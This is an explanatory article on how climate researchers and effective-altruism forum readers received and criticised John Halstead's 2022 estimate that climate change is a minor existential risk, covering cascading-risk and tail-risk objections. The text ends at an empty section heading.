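# Reception and criticism of John Halstead's view that climate change is a minor existential risk

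## What Halstead concluded about climate change and existential risk

John Halstead is a researcher in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. In August 2022 he published *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a report of more than 400 pages on how far climate change threatens humanity's long-term future. He estimated the existential risk from climate change, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, at about 1 in 100,000. The broader term "global catastrophic risk" also covers worldwide disasters from which humanity might recover. Halstead ranked climate change below artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics and nuclear war as a priority for extra effort. Climate-risk researchers, critics of EA and readers on the movement's forum objected, some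 to his estimate and others to his method.

Halstead wrote the report as research for *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that influencing the future thousands of years ahead and beyond is a key moral priority. The book's *Supplementary Materials* page lists the report with other background studies. Halstead has an Oxford doctorate in political philosophy and used to work at the Forethought Foundation and at Founders Pledge, which advises donors. The *Team* page of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) now lists him as director of research, and his GovAI profile, *John Halstead*, lists his subjects as AI misuse and cost-benefit analysis in AI policy.

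### From emissions to damage

Halstead splits climate risk into three uncertain quantities: how much greenhouse gas people emit, how much warming follows, and how much harm the warming does. He thinks emissions and warming will be lower than researchers once feared, and that humanity can survive the harm from any level of warming that is still plausible.

Halstead expects the world to avoid RCP8.5, the very high emissions pathway once treated as the worst case, which gives roughly 4 to 5ºC of warming by 2100. Clean technology has become cheaper much faster than modellers foresaw. By his account, none of nearly 3,000 model projections had solar investment costs falling by more than 6% a year between 2010 and 2020, but they fell by 15% a year. He thinks the medium-low pathway RCP4.5 is the most likely on 2022 policies, and he expects policy to tighten. He also sets a lower upper limit on emissions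 than some researchers, who assume that fossil fuels still hold 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon. Halstead counts only what people could recover, which is 1 to 3 trillion tonnes. Burning all of that would require big advances in coal extraction and, at the same time, a dramatic slowdown in low-carbon technology.

Climate scientists have meanwhile narrowed their estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. On this basis, Halstead estimates that current policy will most likely lead to 2.7ºC of warming above pre-industrial levels, with around a 5% chance of 4ºC. He is slightly more optimistic in the body of the report, where he gives a 5% chance of passing 3.5ºC by 2100. The chance of 6ºC once seemed to be above 10%, but he now puts it well below 1%. If people did burn all recoverable fossil fuels, the most likely result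 would be 7ºC of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5ºC.

Halstead relies on climate-economy models to estimate the economic damage from warming, usually as a share of GDP. He prefers "bottom-up" models, in which economists estimate the harm to each sector, from sources such as floods, crop losses, heat deaths and energy demand, and add it up. These give a loss of about 5% of global GDP at 4ºC. But Halstead also expects income per person to grow by several hundred percent by the end of the century. If it grew by 300%, to four times today's level, a 5% loss would leave it at 3.8 times today's level. Some "top-down" studies, in which economists look for a direct statistical link between climate and total output, find losses of around 25% at 4ºC, which would still leave income at three times today's level. Halstead distrusts the top-down results because they vary widely with the choice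 of model, but his conclusion about average living standards doesn't depend on rejecting them.

Halstead concedes that, despite the average, many people in poor countries could end up worse off than they are today. The bottom-up models also omit tipping points, conflict and any slowing of economic growth, so he considers the 5% figure an underestimate, though he does not know by how much.

Halstead worries most about three tipping points. In some models, once carbon dioxide passes 1,200 parts per million (it was about 415 when he wrote), changes in cloud cover add 8ºC within years to decades, on top of the 5ºC of warming that would already have occurred. He finds it plausible that hundreds of millions of people would die. A collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northwards, would probably weaken the Indian and West African monsoons.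 In models, the chance of a collapse at 4ºC of warming is 1–5%, and he suspects the true figure is higher. A collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would raise the sea by around 5 metres over a century. None of these is a runaway greenhouse, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. That would take at least 3,000 parts per million, more than recoverable fossil fuels could supply, and the Earth has several times been more than 17ºC hotter than now without a runaway greenhouse killing all life.

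### The risk figures

Halstead gives two estimates, both from 2022. One covers direct impact, by which he means harm not immediately caused by people harming each other, such as crop failure or heat deaths. He built several models of the extinction risk from direct impact and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time. In one model, he puts the chance that humanity ever burns all the recoverable fossil fuels at 1 in 500,000, and the chance that doing so causes more than about 9.6ºC of warming at 1 in 6. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 3 million, which in effect assumes that extinction is certain above 9.6ºC and impossible below it. The result depends almost entirely on the 1 in 500,000 figure, which is a judgement about future coal technology and politics.

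The other estimate covers indirect impact, meaning harm that people do to each other when climate change is the ultimate cause. Some of Halstead's critics reject the division between direct and indirect impact. Halstead's main concern is war, and the route he takes most seriously is damaged harvests leading to civil conflict and then to war between states. He finds it hard to see climate change driving a war between the United States and either Russia or China. He considers a war between India and Pakistan, or India and China, more plausible, though he thinks other causes matter more there too. His best guess for the risk of an existential catastrophe by indirect routes is on the order of 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. He warns of false precision, since there is hardly any literature on many of the inputs.

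He sets these numbers against forecasts for other dangers, several of them from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events.

| Danger | Event | Chance | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change, direct | Human extinction, over all time | Hard to raise above 1 in 100,000 | Halstead's models |
| Climate change, indirect | Existential catastrophe | About 1 in 100,000; hard to raise above 1 in 1,000 | Halstead's model of great-power war |
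| AI | Human extinction this century | Around 4% | 2017 survey of AI researchers |
| Synthetic biology | Death of more than 95% of people by 2100 | Around 0.7% | Metaculus |
| Nuclear weapons | A thermonuclear war by 2070 | 8% | Metaculus |

The rows measure different outcomes. A thermonuclear war need not be an existential catastrophe, and even the loss of 95% of humanity might not be permanent. Still, the 0.7% for synthetic biology is 700 times Halstead's best guess for indirect climate risk and seven times his pessimistic figure. The ranking would probably stay the same even if his climate numbers were too low by a factor of a hundred, provided the forecasts for the other dangers are not far too high.

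### What "minor" means

Halstead believes that climate change is unlikely to end humanity and that extra effort does more good elsewhere, but he denies that climate change matters little. Critics often conflate these three claims. He calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world, wants governments and companies to spend more on it, and helped to set up a climate fund at Founders Pledge that has moved millions of dollars to charities. "Minor" therefore describes only the probability of permanent ruin. The risk of a disaster that killed fifty million people but left civilisation standing would add very little to that probability.

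Even a sympathetic reader can easily confuse the claims. *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously* (2022), posted on the EA forum about six weeks after the report, quotes Halstead as saying that other problems are "more pressing than climate change" and calls this a "relative dismissal". In the quoted sentence, Halstead asks readers not to confuse that claim with the claim that climate change doesn't matter at all. The post does disagree with him about whether longtermists should put more of their own money into the problem.

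### The argument from neglect

That disagreement depends on the value of the next unit of money or work, given what society already spends. If a problem is already well funded, the best opportunities have probably been taken. Halstead puts society's spending on climate change at about $1 trillion, and philanthropists' at about $10 billion a year. He asks readers to imagine that only a few hundred people thought climate change important, that philanthropists gave it a few million dollars, and that the international bodies in charge had the budget of a McDonald's restaurant. He says the other global catastrophic risks are in that state or worse. He adds that his ranking holds even for someone who cares only about people alive today, because he thinks the other dangers are large within this century.

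A commenter in the forum thread replied that this was overstated, because many experts and members of the public already tell pollsters that nuclear, biological and AI risks are important. Governments devote a lot of money and attention to nuclear proliferation, and biodefence has received billions of dollars, even if that spending was not aimed at the worst pandemics. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, two funders with priorities close to Halstead's, were together spending hundreds of millions a year. The commenter also doubted that money was the only problem with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty behind the McDonald's comparison, since its budget is small largely because states have failed to agree. Halstead answered that these were good points and he would amend the passage, but his forum summary still had the original wording in July 2025.

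The correction weakens the rhetoric more than the conclusion. The same commenter still called the underinvestment absurd, and several billion dollars a year is less than 1% of a trillion. The point about the treaty is more awkward for Halstead, because if disputes between governments hold a field back, low spending is a poor guide to what the next dollar would achieve. The argument from neglect also relies on 2022 budgets, so it will become outdated as budgets change.

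### Looser uses of "existential threat"

Many people who call climate change an existential threat are not estimating the odds of extinction. In 2021, Joe Biden called it the existential crisis of our time. The academic paper *The existential risk space of climate change* defines existential risk by whose existence is in danger, whether a person, a community, a nation state or humanity. On that definition, sea-level rise that submerges an island state is an existential risk, which is consistent with Halstead's figures.

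Five experts answered the question for Gizmodo's *Is Climate Change an Existential Threat?*, and they mostly meant different things by "existential threat". Kennedy Mbeva, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, pointed to those same island states. The psychologist Renée Lertzman meant that climate change forces people to ask what a good life is. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò sees the danger in political systems that fail to protect people from ecological harm. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, prefers the term "global catastrophic risk", because people might survive the collapse of their civilisation. The climatologist Michael Mann comes nearest to contradicting Halstead. He thinks extinction very unlikely in all but the most severe scenarios but finds a collapse of civilisation "easy to envision". Halstead's definition would cover such a collapse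 if it were permanent. Mann gives neither a probability nor a duration, so it is hard to tell how much the two disagree.

Some climate scientists agree with Halstead on the narrow question of extinction. Daniel Swain, in UCLA's *Climate change is a catastrophe. But is it an 'existential threat'?*, rejects the label "existential threat" and the popular idea that warming becomes self-sustaining past some level. Adam Schlosser of MIT told the MIT Climate Portal that nuclear war and pandemics are far greater existential risks, though he understands why people use the phrase to draw attention to the climate. *Existential Change*, a book chapter from within existential risk studies, objects to treating the question as yes-or-no, since a threat to humanity's existence is a matter of likelihood. Halstead does state his answer as a likelihood.

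### Torres and the "rosy picture"

Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, had criticised how it treats climate change before Halstead's report appeared. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), published in Current Affairs, Torres argued that longtermists give climate change low priority unless it causes a runaway greenhouse effect, even though the best science predicts famine, mass migration and war without one. Torres repeated this criticism in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022), and named Halstead. Torres wrote that nobody could read the work of Halstead or of 80,000 Hours, the EA careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, without "coming away with a rosy picture of the climate crisis".

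Much of the evidence concerns MacAskill's book. The blog post *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022) reproduces passages in which Torres finds an "insouciant attitude" in two of MacAskill's claims: that it is hard to see how even 7 to 10ºC of warming could lead directly to civilisational collapse, and that at 15ºC the heat would stay below lethal limits for crops in most regions. Torres asked Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist at Exeter, about the section on agriculture. Lenton called the claim about 15ºC "complete nonsense" and said that even 3ºC brings major challenges for farming and for where people can live. Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse at Cambridge, said that 10ºC would expose billions of people to lethal heat and probably displace billions. Kemp thought it "silly and simplistic" to rule out collapse because crops would still grow somewhere.

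An unnamed commenter on the article responded by going back to the sources Torres had cited. 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* warns that warming could destabilise society and put millions into poverty. Halstead calls the problem one of the world's most important. In a forum post, ozymandias predicts that lots of people will die. The commenter thought it an egregious misrepresentation to call any of this rosy.

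The reader is right about Halstead's stated views. Torres has a better case on emphasis, since a good deal of Halstead's summary covers falling emissions and rising incomes, which could reassure a hurried reader. MacAskill's passage is also darker than Torres's extracts suggest. *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes the sentences just before the one about collapse, where MacAskill predicts "enormous harm" to tropical countries and calls it a "colossal injustice".

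The claim about crops at 15ºC is weaker. Another comment under the Bulletin article points out that crops die at around 45 to 47ºC but lose nearly all their yield at around 30 to 34ºC if the heat comes at flowering time, so they can survive and still produce almost no food. That is a serious error in MacAskill's book, but it would not change Halstead's simplest estimate, which already counts everything above 9.6ºC as fatal. Kemp's objection about "a plethora of cascading impacts" is a greater challenge to that estimate. If failures can spread from one system to another at 3 or 4ºC, a model that counts such warming as safe omits the most important part of the risk.

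## The objection that climate damage cascades through society

A cascading risk is the risk that one failure triggers others across connected systems such as food, finance and government. For example, a drought ruins a harvest, exporters ban grain sales, prices jump in the countries that import it, and a weak government falls as a result. Systemic risk is the broader idea that the connections within a system can make the whole system fail, even though each part could have survived its own shock. Both differ from a climate tipping point, which is a threshold in the physical climate, such as the warming at which an ice sheet begins an unstoppable collapse. A cascade through society can start with either a tipping point or an ordinary drought.

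Gideon Futerman, who researches existential risk, asked early in the forum thread under *Climate Change & Longtermism* why the report never mentions cascading or systemic risk and ignores vulnerability and exposure. In disaster research, a hazard is the damaging event, vulnerability is how easily it harms a society, and exposure is how much lies in its path. Futerman thought Halstead had studied little besides the hazards, and asked why he hadn't cited several papers on climate change and global catastrophe.

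Halstead replied that he had read the papers and had answered many of their points without naming them. He said that he had covered cascading risks implicitly in several places, and that discussing them explicitly would not change his conclusions. He also rejected the idea that "everything is connected", if that meant that mild climatic changes could bring society down. A pseudonymous critic, A.C. Skraeling, called this a caricature of complex systems theory, the study of how the behaviour of a whole arises from interactions among its parts. When Halstead pointed out that he had covered tipping points at length, Skraeling answered that tipping points, cascading risks and systemic risks are different. Skraeling is right about this, but the omission matters only if cascades could add much to the risk.

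### What the papers say about food and collapse

Futerman named three papers. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had come out only two weeks before Halstead's report. In the other two, both from 2021, food is the main route from climate change to collapse.

Beard, Holt and colleagues (2021) concede in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* that nobody had yet described a clear and credible mechanism by which climate change could cause a global catastrophe. They compare the state of the field to research on nuclear war before the work on nuclear winter in the early 1980s. They aim to build a framework for finding such a mechanism, and illustrate it with a "global systems death spiral" between the living world, the food system and politics. In this spiral, damaged ecosystems lead to poorer soils and fewer pollinators, while climate change brings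 worse growing conditions, more pests, and extreme weather that interrupts the transport and storage of food. Food shortages then aggravate conflict and state failure. If the resulting social changes damage the environment further, the cycle repeats, and a shrinking society may no longer have the resources to break it.

When the authors posted the paper on the EA Forum, Halstead challenged what it said about food. He cited studies projecting that crop yields will rise by 25% to 150% by 2050, and compared this with climate losses of up to about 20% for major crops at 5ºC. He also cited an estimate that reserves of phosphate, which farmers need for fertiliser, would last 300 to 400 years. One of the authors answered that they were worried about sudden, worldwide disruption of the food supply. This is a fair distinction, because harvests in several major producing regions can fail in the same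 year even if average yields are far higher than today's. But Halstead had also asked how likely such a disruption was over the next 30 or 80 years, and the paper gives no figure.

Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, assessed how much evidence there is for each step from climate change through hunger to collapse. They went through about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data from 1990 onwards. Of these, 20 dealt with deaths in conflict, 12 with emigration and 9 with starvation. They drew each study as a diagram, with arrows showing which factors increase or decrease others, and merged the 41 diagrams into one, whose 39 variables and 105 links form about 32,000 feedback loops.

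In the merged diagram, extreme weather and lost irrigation water cut food production. Whether people go hungry then depends on trade, prices, subsidies and infrastructure. Hunger leads to starvation, conflict and migration. Migrants put pressure on food and services in the countries they reach, which can cause conflict there. Conflict then makes hunger worse. Trade protects a country from its own bad harvest but exposes it to other countries' export bans.

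Richards and colleagues report that they found no study connecting starvation, conflict or emigration to the collapse of a society, because no modern society has collapsed in their sense. About two thirds of the studies cover particular regions or countries, mostly in Africa, the Middle East and Asia. The diagram also shows only the direction of each effect. A factor that raises the risk of conflict by 1% gets the same kind of arrow as one that doubles it, so the 32,000 loops count possible routes and don't measure danger. Halstead posted the diagram in the thread and said he saw no argument in the paper against his view that the global food system will survive. He was right as far as the size of the risk goes. The paper is a stronger objection to his claim to have covered everything, because it documents feedbacks that a sum of separate damages would leave out.

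Both papers also point to older societies, such as the Classic Maya and the Akkadian Empire, whose collapse researchers have linked to drought. In a second exchange with Futerman in November 2022, Halstead replied that these collapses were local, that the climate had usually cooled, and that more than 90% of people then worked in farming. Futerman accepted that the analogy was imperfect but thought it still had some value as evidence because there is so little other evidence. Richards and colleagues themselves warn that these societies were relatively isolated. Their collapses are therefore weak evidence about global cascades, since they lacked the connections through which damage could spread today.

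### Whether "direct" and "indirect" cover everything

Halstead's main defence in the 2022 thread is that every impact of climate change is either direct or indirect, and he assessed both kinds, so he assessed the total. The argument is valid, and its first premise is true almost by definition, since any harm either has people harming people as its immediate cause or doesn't. The conclusion therefore depends on the second premise, as Halstead acknowledged when he said he had covered the overall risk "insofar as" he had covered both parts accurately.

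Skraeling objected that a set of categories can be complete and still useless. For example, sorting all phenomena by whether their names have an odd or even number of letters would leave nothing out. Halstead accepted the comparison. He said that if he sorted viruses that way and got the risk right for both groups, he would have assessed the risk from viruses. Skraeling answered that this would follow only if the sole purpose of a method were to ensure that its categories are complete.

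Halstead is right about the logic, but the analogy also shows how little this helps his case. Sorting viruses by spelling doesn't help anyone get the assessment right, and it would hide the danger of catching two viruses at once if one fell in each group and the analyst never looked at them together.

A complete list of causes can still miss interactions between them. Suppose a country can get through a failed harvest by importing grain, and can get through a foreign export ban by eating its own harvest. An analyst who studies each event alone finds no famine from either and adds the two results to get zero. But if both happen in the same year, people starve. The analyst can also misjudge how often that happens by assuming the events are independent. If each has a 1 in 10 chance in any year and they are independent, both will happen in the same year about once in a hundred years. If the drought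 that ruins the harvest also makes neighbouring countries ban exports, both could happen almost once in ten years.

*Existential Change*, a 2024 chapter by Beard and Kemp, considers what could happen if governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a nuclear war then stopped the spraying for a long time, the suppressed warming would return quickly, and the survivors would face both disasters at once. Estimates based on temperature alone also leave out social conditions. The chapter argues that 3ºC of warming could be manageable in a world of cooperation and good technology, but catastrophic in one full of conflict and distrust.

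Interactions can also reduce harm. Trade and aid exist partly to stop a local failure from spreading. A commenter on a related forum post argued that a longer causal chain is more likely to meet opposing effects and should have a weaker overall effect. So leaving out interactions makes Halstead's estimate less certain, but doesn't by itself show that it is far too low.

Halstead studied some chains of effects, such as damaged harvests leading to war, and told Futerman that he regarded much of his report as an assessment of cascading risk. He also said that his conclusion would hold even if climate damage, civil conflict, war and economic losses all worked "in concert", but he didn't show a calculation for that combined case, which is the one in dispute.

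Futerman also complained that "indirect" had in practice become a name for "the rest", a much larger set of effects than the direct ones that had received much less analysis. Halstead's preferred climate-economy models cover many direct costs, but the only indirect effect he quantified was great-power war. Futerman asked for a source for the claim that this was the main indirect effect. Halstead said that it was the most obvious one and asked which effect Futerman thought more important. Answering that question requires ranking the effects one at a time, but Futerman was arguing that several moderate effects could combine to cause harm that none of them could cause alone.

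The model of indirect risk also assumes that most existential risk comes from AI, engineered pandemics and technologies not yet foreseen. Halstead told Futerman that he took this largely as given. On that assumption, climate change can matter only by making those dangers worse. Futerman replied that this holds only if a single hazard kills nearly everyone. If civilisation collapsed first, from whatever combination of causes, Futerman argued, much smaller hazards could kill the survivors.

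### Futerman's scenario

Halstead repeatedly asked for a concrete story, and Futerman eventually wrote one. It runs as follows.

1. Countries adapt to climate change with sea walls and other defences that need constant upkeep. Farming becomes concentrated in the few regions where the climate is still good.
2. A disaster hits several of these critical places at once. Governments divert money to them, and the economic shock leaves less for maintaining defences elsewhere.
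3. Unrest spreads, governments spend still more on containing it, and a mid-sized economy collapses almost completely.
4. Climate change has meanwhile increased the number of people who want to kill everyone. One of them releases an engineered pandemic, which kills 1% of the world's population during a major drought. The global economy collapses, and a war over water between mid-sized powers draws in larger ones.
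5. The Indian government fails to relieve a famine in a Muslim-majority region. A police massacre turns protest into rebellion, and the government falls.
6. A major economy defaults on its debts. China, also short of water, cuts off the source of the Brahmaputra, a river that flows on into India. Someone uses a tactical nuclear weapon. Global nuclear war doesn't follow, but markets collapse.
7. Nobody can now afford to maintain the defences against climate change, so the damage keeps growing.

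Halstead's report had covered many of the links in Futerman's story, including drought, damage to food production, civil conflict, war between India and China, and the possibility that climate change leads to the use of biological weapons. His summary does not mention defences that fail for lack of upkeep or debt crises that spread from country to country. Futerman's story depends on these two links because they explain why one disaster leaves the world less able to cope with the next.

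Futerman called the scenario flawed and said it was probably not the most plausible one. Its fourth step is especially weak, because the pandemic is the largest single shock and Futerman offered no evidence that climate change would make more people want to cause one. The scenario also stops well short of extinction, and Futerman left Halstead to imagine the rest. A pandemic that killed 1% of humanity, some 80 million people, would be among the worst disasters in history, but Futerman explicitly ruled out a global nuclear war.

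A long sequence of events also quickly becomes improbable. If each of seven steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 128 chance. At 20% per step, it would be about 1 in 78,000. Futerman answered that this was only one of thousands of such scenarios. That could support his argument, since a thousand separate routes with a 1 in 100,000 chance each would add up to about 1%. But he has not listed those routes, and many of them would share the same doubtful steps. Halstead didn't reply to the scenario in the thread, which another commenter found worrying.

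Futerman agreed that a cascade was unlikely to lead straight to extinction, but argued that a collapse of civilisation could still be existential if climate change also made recovery harder. Halstead would count a permanent collapse as existential, and he accepted in his summary that extreme warming would hinder recovery. But he denied that plausible levels of warming would hinder it much, citing the low losses in climate-economy models. In the later exchange he added that people already live comfortably in places with average temperatures of both 10ºC and 25ºC, and that our ancestors survived when the world was about 4ºC warmer.

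The temperature comparison is good evidence that some people would survive. The economic models are much less relevant, because they describe a working world economy with trade, irrigation and air conditioning, most of which the survivors of a collapse would have lost. Beard and colleagues point out that large states appeared only in the unusually stable climate of the last 12,000 years or so, and nobody knows how well farming societies could rebuild outside it. Futerman found no sources in the fullest discussion of recovery in Halstead's report. Recovery is one of the least supported parts of Halstead's case, though his critics have little evidence about it either.

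### Whether the argument proves too much

In his most general reply, in November 2022, Halstead argued that if climate change could set off a fatal cascade, so could many other problems that do similar or greater economic damage. His examples included badly priced water, antibiotic resistance, immigration restrictions, bans on genetically modified food, poor monetary policy, housing regulation and the war on drugs. He said that if each carried a risk like the one his critics assign to climate change, the total would be so large that "doom is almost certain". He added that a world that fragile would probably never have reached its present level of technology.

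Futerman agreed that such problems could all add to systemic risk, and thought this a reason to study them together. He did not accept that they pointed to certain doom, and the arithmetic supports him. Halstead named about a dozen problems and supposed that each might carry a risk of up to 1 percentage point, which adds up to at most about 12%. That is alarming but far from certain. Problems that do similar economic damage may also differ in their power to start cascades. Climate change could ruin harvests on several continents in one summer, whereas housing regulation makes people poorer year after year. Antibiotic resistance and badly priced water are better examples for Halstead, since both weaken systems that a society needs in an emergency. His critics need to explain why climate change deserves more attention than those two.

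Halstead also argued that if society were as sensitive as Futerman thought, past droughts and floods should already have set off catastrophes. The world was poorer in 1980, and poorer still in the 1920s, so it was less able to cope with bad weather. Yet far fewer people die in weather disasters now than a century ago.

Futerman replied that the world has become more connected as well as richer, so some kinds of vulnerability have grown. He added that a cascade with a 5% chance per century would probably not have happened yet, because today's global economy is much less than a century old. This is correct, since the chance of 40 years without a cascade at that rate is about 98%, so four decades without one are almost no evidence against such a risk. Halstead's evidence does rule out the more extreme view that routine heatwaves and crop losses could bring down civilisation. But it can't show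 whether a rarer combination could, because the falling death toll comes from disasters in which trade, aid and government kept working.

Halstead's most important reply in defence of his ranking is that other dangers cascade too. If many people could make biological weapons, trade and travel might stop again and again. He thinks that problems with greater direct risks generally have greater indirect ones. Futerman was very sceptical of this rule, and it may well fail for a problem that does moderate harm to many systems at once. But he agreed that AI and engineered pandemics also create systemic risk, and said that his approach was never only about climate. Halstead's ranking is therefore in a stronger position than his estimate. To overturn the ranking, a critic would have to show that cascades add much more to climate risk than to the risk from AI or pandemics, which Futerman didn't try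 to do.

### The same dispute at 80,000 Hours

A similar argument took place in 2022 under a forum post containing part of 80,000 Hours' climate profile. In the profile, 80,000 Hours guesses that the indirect risk of extinction from climate change is at most ten times the direct risk. A footnote explains why people should usually work on the other dangers directly. It compares humanity to a company with failing sources of income. If many are failing in different ways, the company should look for a common cause, such as its culture. But there are few ways for humanity to go extinct, so it makes more sense to deal with each one directly.

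A commenter posting as jackva saw no basis for the factor of ten, because a problem could have almost no chance of killing everyone directly and still make other dangers much worse. The commenter also objected that the footnote assumes direct work succeeds. If the safety of AI turned out to depend entirely on relations between states in 2035, for example, technical work on AI would achieve nothing. Another commenter, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, doubted that anyone could draw a rigorous line between direct and indirect risk, and described a possible route to disaster in which a heatwave in South Asia leads to migration, rising tension and the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

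A commenter who shared Halstead's position answered this objection. The commenter said that food prices had risen steeply between 2004 and 2011, by more than in any forecast of climate damage they had seen, and civilisation had survived. They accepted that India and Pakistan might fight over water, but argued that by the same reasoning bad water pricing was also a cause of war. They added that nobody had ever argued that working on climate change was the best way to prevent engineered pandemics.

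jackva had not claimed that, and conceded that the profile's conclusion might be roughly right even if its reasoning was poor. The reply also misses part of the case for climate work. Cutting emissions could be a poor way to prevent pandemics, a poor way to prevent nuclear war and a poor way to prevent famine, and still be worthwhile because it helps a little with all of them. To compare it fairly with work on pandemics alone, one would have to add up those small benefits, and neither side in the thread did so.

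## The objection that extreme outcomes are neglected

Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are improbable but far worse than the expected one. Some critics who think Halstead neglects it fear that the planet will warm much more than he expects. Others accept his forecast of the warming but think that even 3 or 4ºC could do far more damage than economists project. Halstead's analysis could also be wrong, in which case the true risk could be much higher than 1 in 100,000 regardless of how much the planet warms.

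### Extreme warming

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues call for much more research on the worst cases, and they count warming of 3ºC or more by 2100 as extreme. When they wrote, the world was on course for between 2.1 and 3.9ºC. They argue that falling emissions would not rule out extreme warming, because the planet's own responses could keep greenhouse gas concentrations high. Thawing permafrost releases methane and carbon dioxide, drought and fire release carbon from the Amazon, and forests and oceans may absorb a smaller share of what people emit. Climate models also differ so much that a hot result (the 75th percentile) for the second-highest of the main emissions pathways is well above a cool result (the 25th percentile) for the highest. The paper gives no probability of collapse or extinction, and treats the uncertainty as a reason for more research.

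As evidence of neglect, Kemp and colleagues cite *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), a study of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The study used software to count how often the reports mention each level of warming, and compared the counts with how likely each level was. Warming of 1.5 and 2ºC received far more attention than its likelihood warranted, while warming of 3ºC and above was "severely neglected". A follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, dated the shift to the IPCC's fifth assessment.

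Halstead said in the thread under *Climate Change & Longtermism* that this was just not true. He wrote that almost every study of climate impacts reports what happens at 4.4ºC, and that almost every chart in the IPCC's volume on impacts includes that level. The studies reach 4.4ºC by using the RCP8.5 pathway, so a search for temperatures will miss many of them. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, counted pathways instead and found that RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's two most recent volumes on impacts. Burgess had reviewed part of Halstead's report, but so had Goodwin Gibbins, a co-author of *Climate Endgame*.

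Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that a pathway only specifies what people emit, so a study can use RCP8.5 without assessing extreme risk. This seems right, and the two counts are compatible. We can learn something about a world at 4.4ºC from a paper that estimates maize yields under RCP8.5, which is Halstead's point, but we can't learn what happens if the maize fails during a financial crisis. Halstead has shown that researchers study high temperatures, but Kemp and colleagues are complaining mainly about a shortage of research on catastrophes. A climate scientist in Halstead's thread partly agreed with them, and had seen no strong evidence that the IPCC systematically understates risks but thought it should say more about unlikely outcomes with severe effects.

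### The 18% claim

Halstead also checked some of the numbers in *Climate Endgame*. The paper gives an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5ºC, citing the IPCC's 2021 report. The IPCC's best estimate is 3ºC, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4ºC, which Halstead reads as a 66% chance, and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5ºC, which means a 90% chance.

A 66% range leaves 34% outside it. If that splits evenly between the two ends, there is a 17% chance that sensitivity is above 4ºC. By the same reasoning, there is a 5% chance that it is above 5ºC. The chance that it is above 4.5ºC must then be between 5% and 17%, so 18% is too high.

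Halstead acknowledged that the split may be uneven, since the IPCC doesn't specify it. Kemp and colleagues describe the distribution as heavy-tailed, with very high values more likely than very low ones. But the split would have to be very lopsided to give 18%. At most 10% can lie above 5ºC, so at least 8% would have to lie between 4.5 and 5ºC. If higher values get steadily less likely, at least another 8% would lie between 4 and 4.5ºC. That would put at least 26% above 4ºC and at most 8% below 2.5ºC, a ratio of more than three to one. Halstead was therefore right that the 18% does not follow from the source. The journal does not appear to have published a correction.

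He found another error, which understated the paper's case. Kemp and colleagues wrote that faster economic growth could make RCP8.5 "35% more likely", but the 2018 study they cite found a greater than 35% probability that concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5. The difference is large, since a 10% chance that becomes 35% more likely is only 13.5%.

Neither slip makes much difference to estimates of the existential risk. If the true chance of a sensitivity above 4.5ºC is around 10%, the paper overstated it by a factor of about two, while Halstead and his critics disagree about the existential risk by factors of a hundred or more.

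### The outlook in 2026

Climate modellers have since dropped SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, from their main set of pathways. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the pathways that will feed into the next IPCC assessment. They judged that emissions as high as SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. They also called plausibility a subjective judgement, declined to attach probabilities to their pathways, and accepted that the future could fall outside the range. RealClimate (2026), a climate science blog, denied that the change was an admission of error, on the grounds that modellers had planned the new set for years. In July, Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, reported that the final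 version of the highest new pathway has less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5.

*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) estimates that current policies would lead to 2.8ºC of warming by 2100, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 3.7ºC and about a 2% chance of 4ºC or more. In 2022, Halstead estimated 2.7ºC, with about a 5% chance of 4ºC or more. His forecast for this century has held up well, and the newer estimate gives a lower probability to the extreme warming he was criticised for neglecting.

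Extreme warming looks more plausible after 2100. Temperatures keep rising as long as emissions stay above zero, and on the same pathway warming reaches about 3.7ºC by 2150. Hausfather and colleagues also considered a pathway on which governments roll back their climate policies. Warming on that pathway is about 3.3ºC in 2100, with an upper end of 4.4ºC, and eventually reaches roughly the level of the old RCP8.5. They used provisional pathways, and the final version of the highest one is lower. Even so, *Climate Endgame* argues that the world could reach very high temperatures slowly, through a longer period of emissions, and that argument doesn't depend on RCP8.5.

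### Extreme damage from moderate warming

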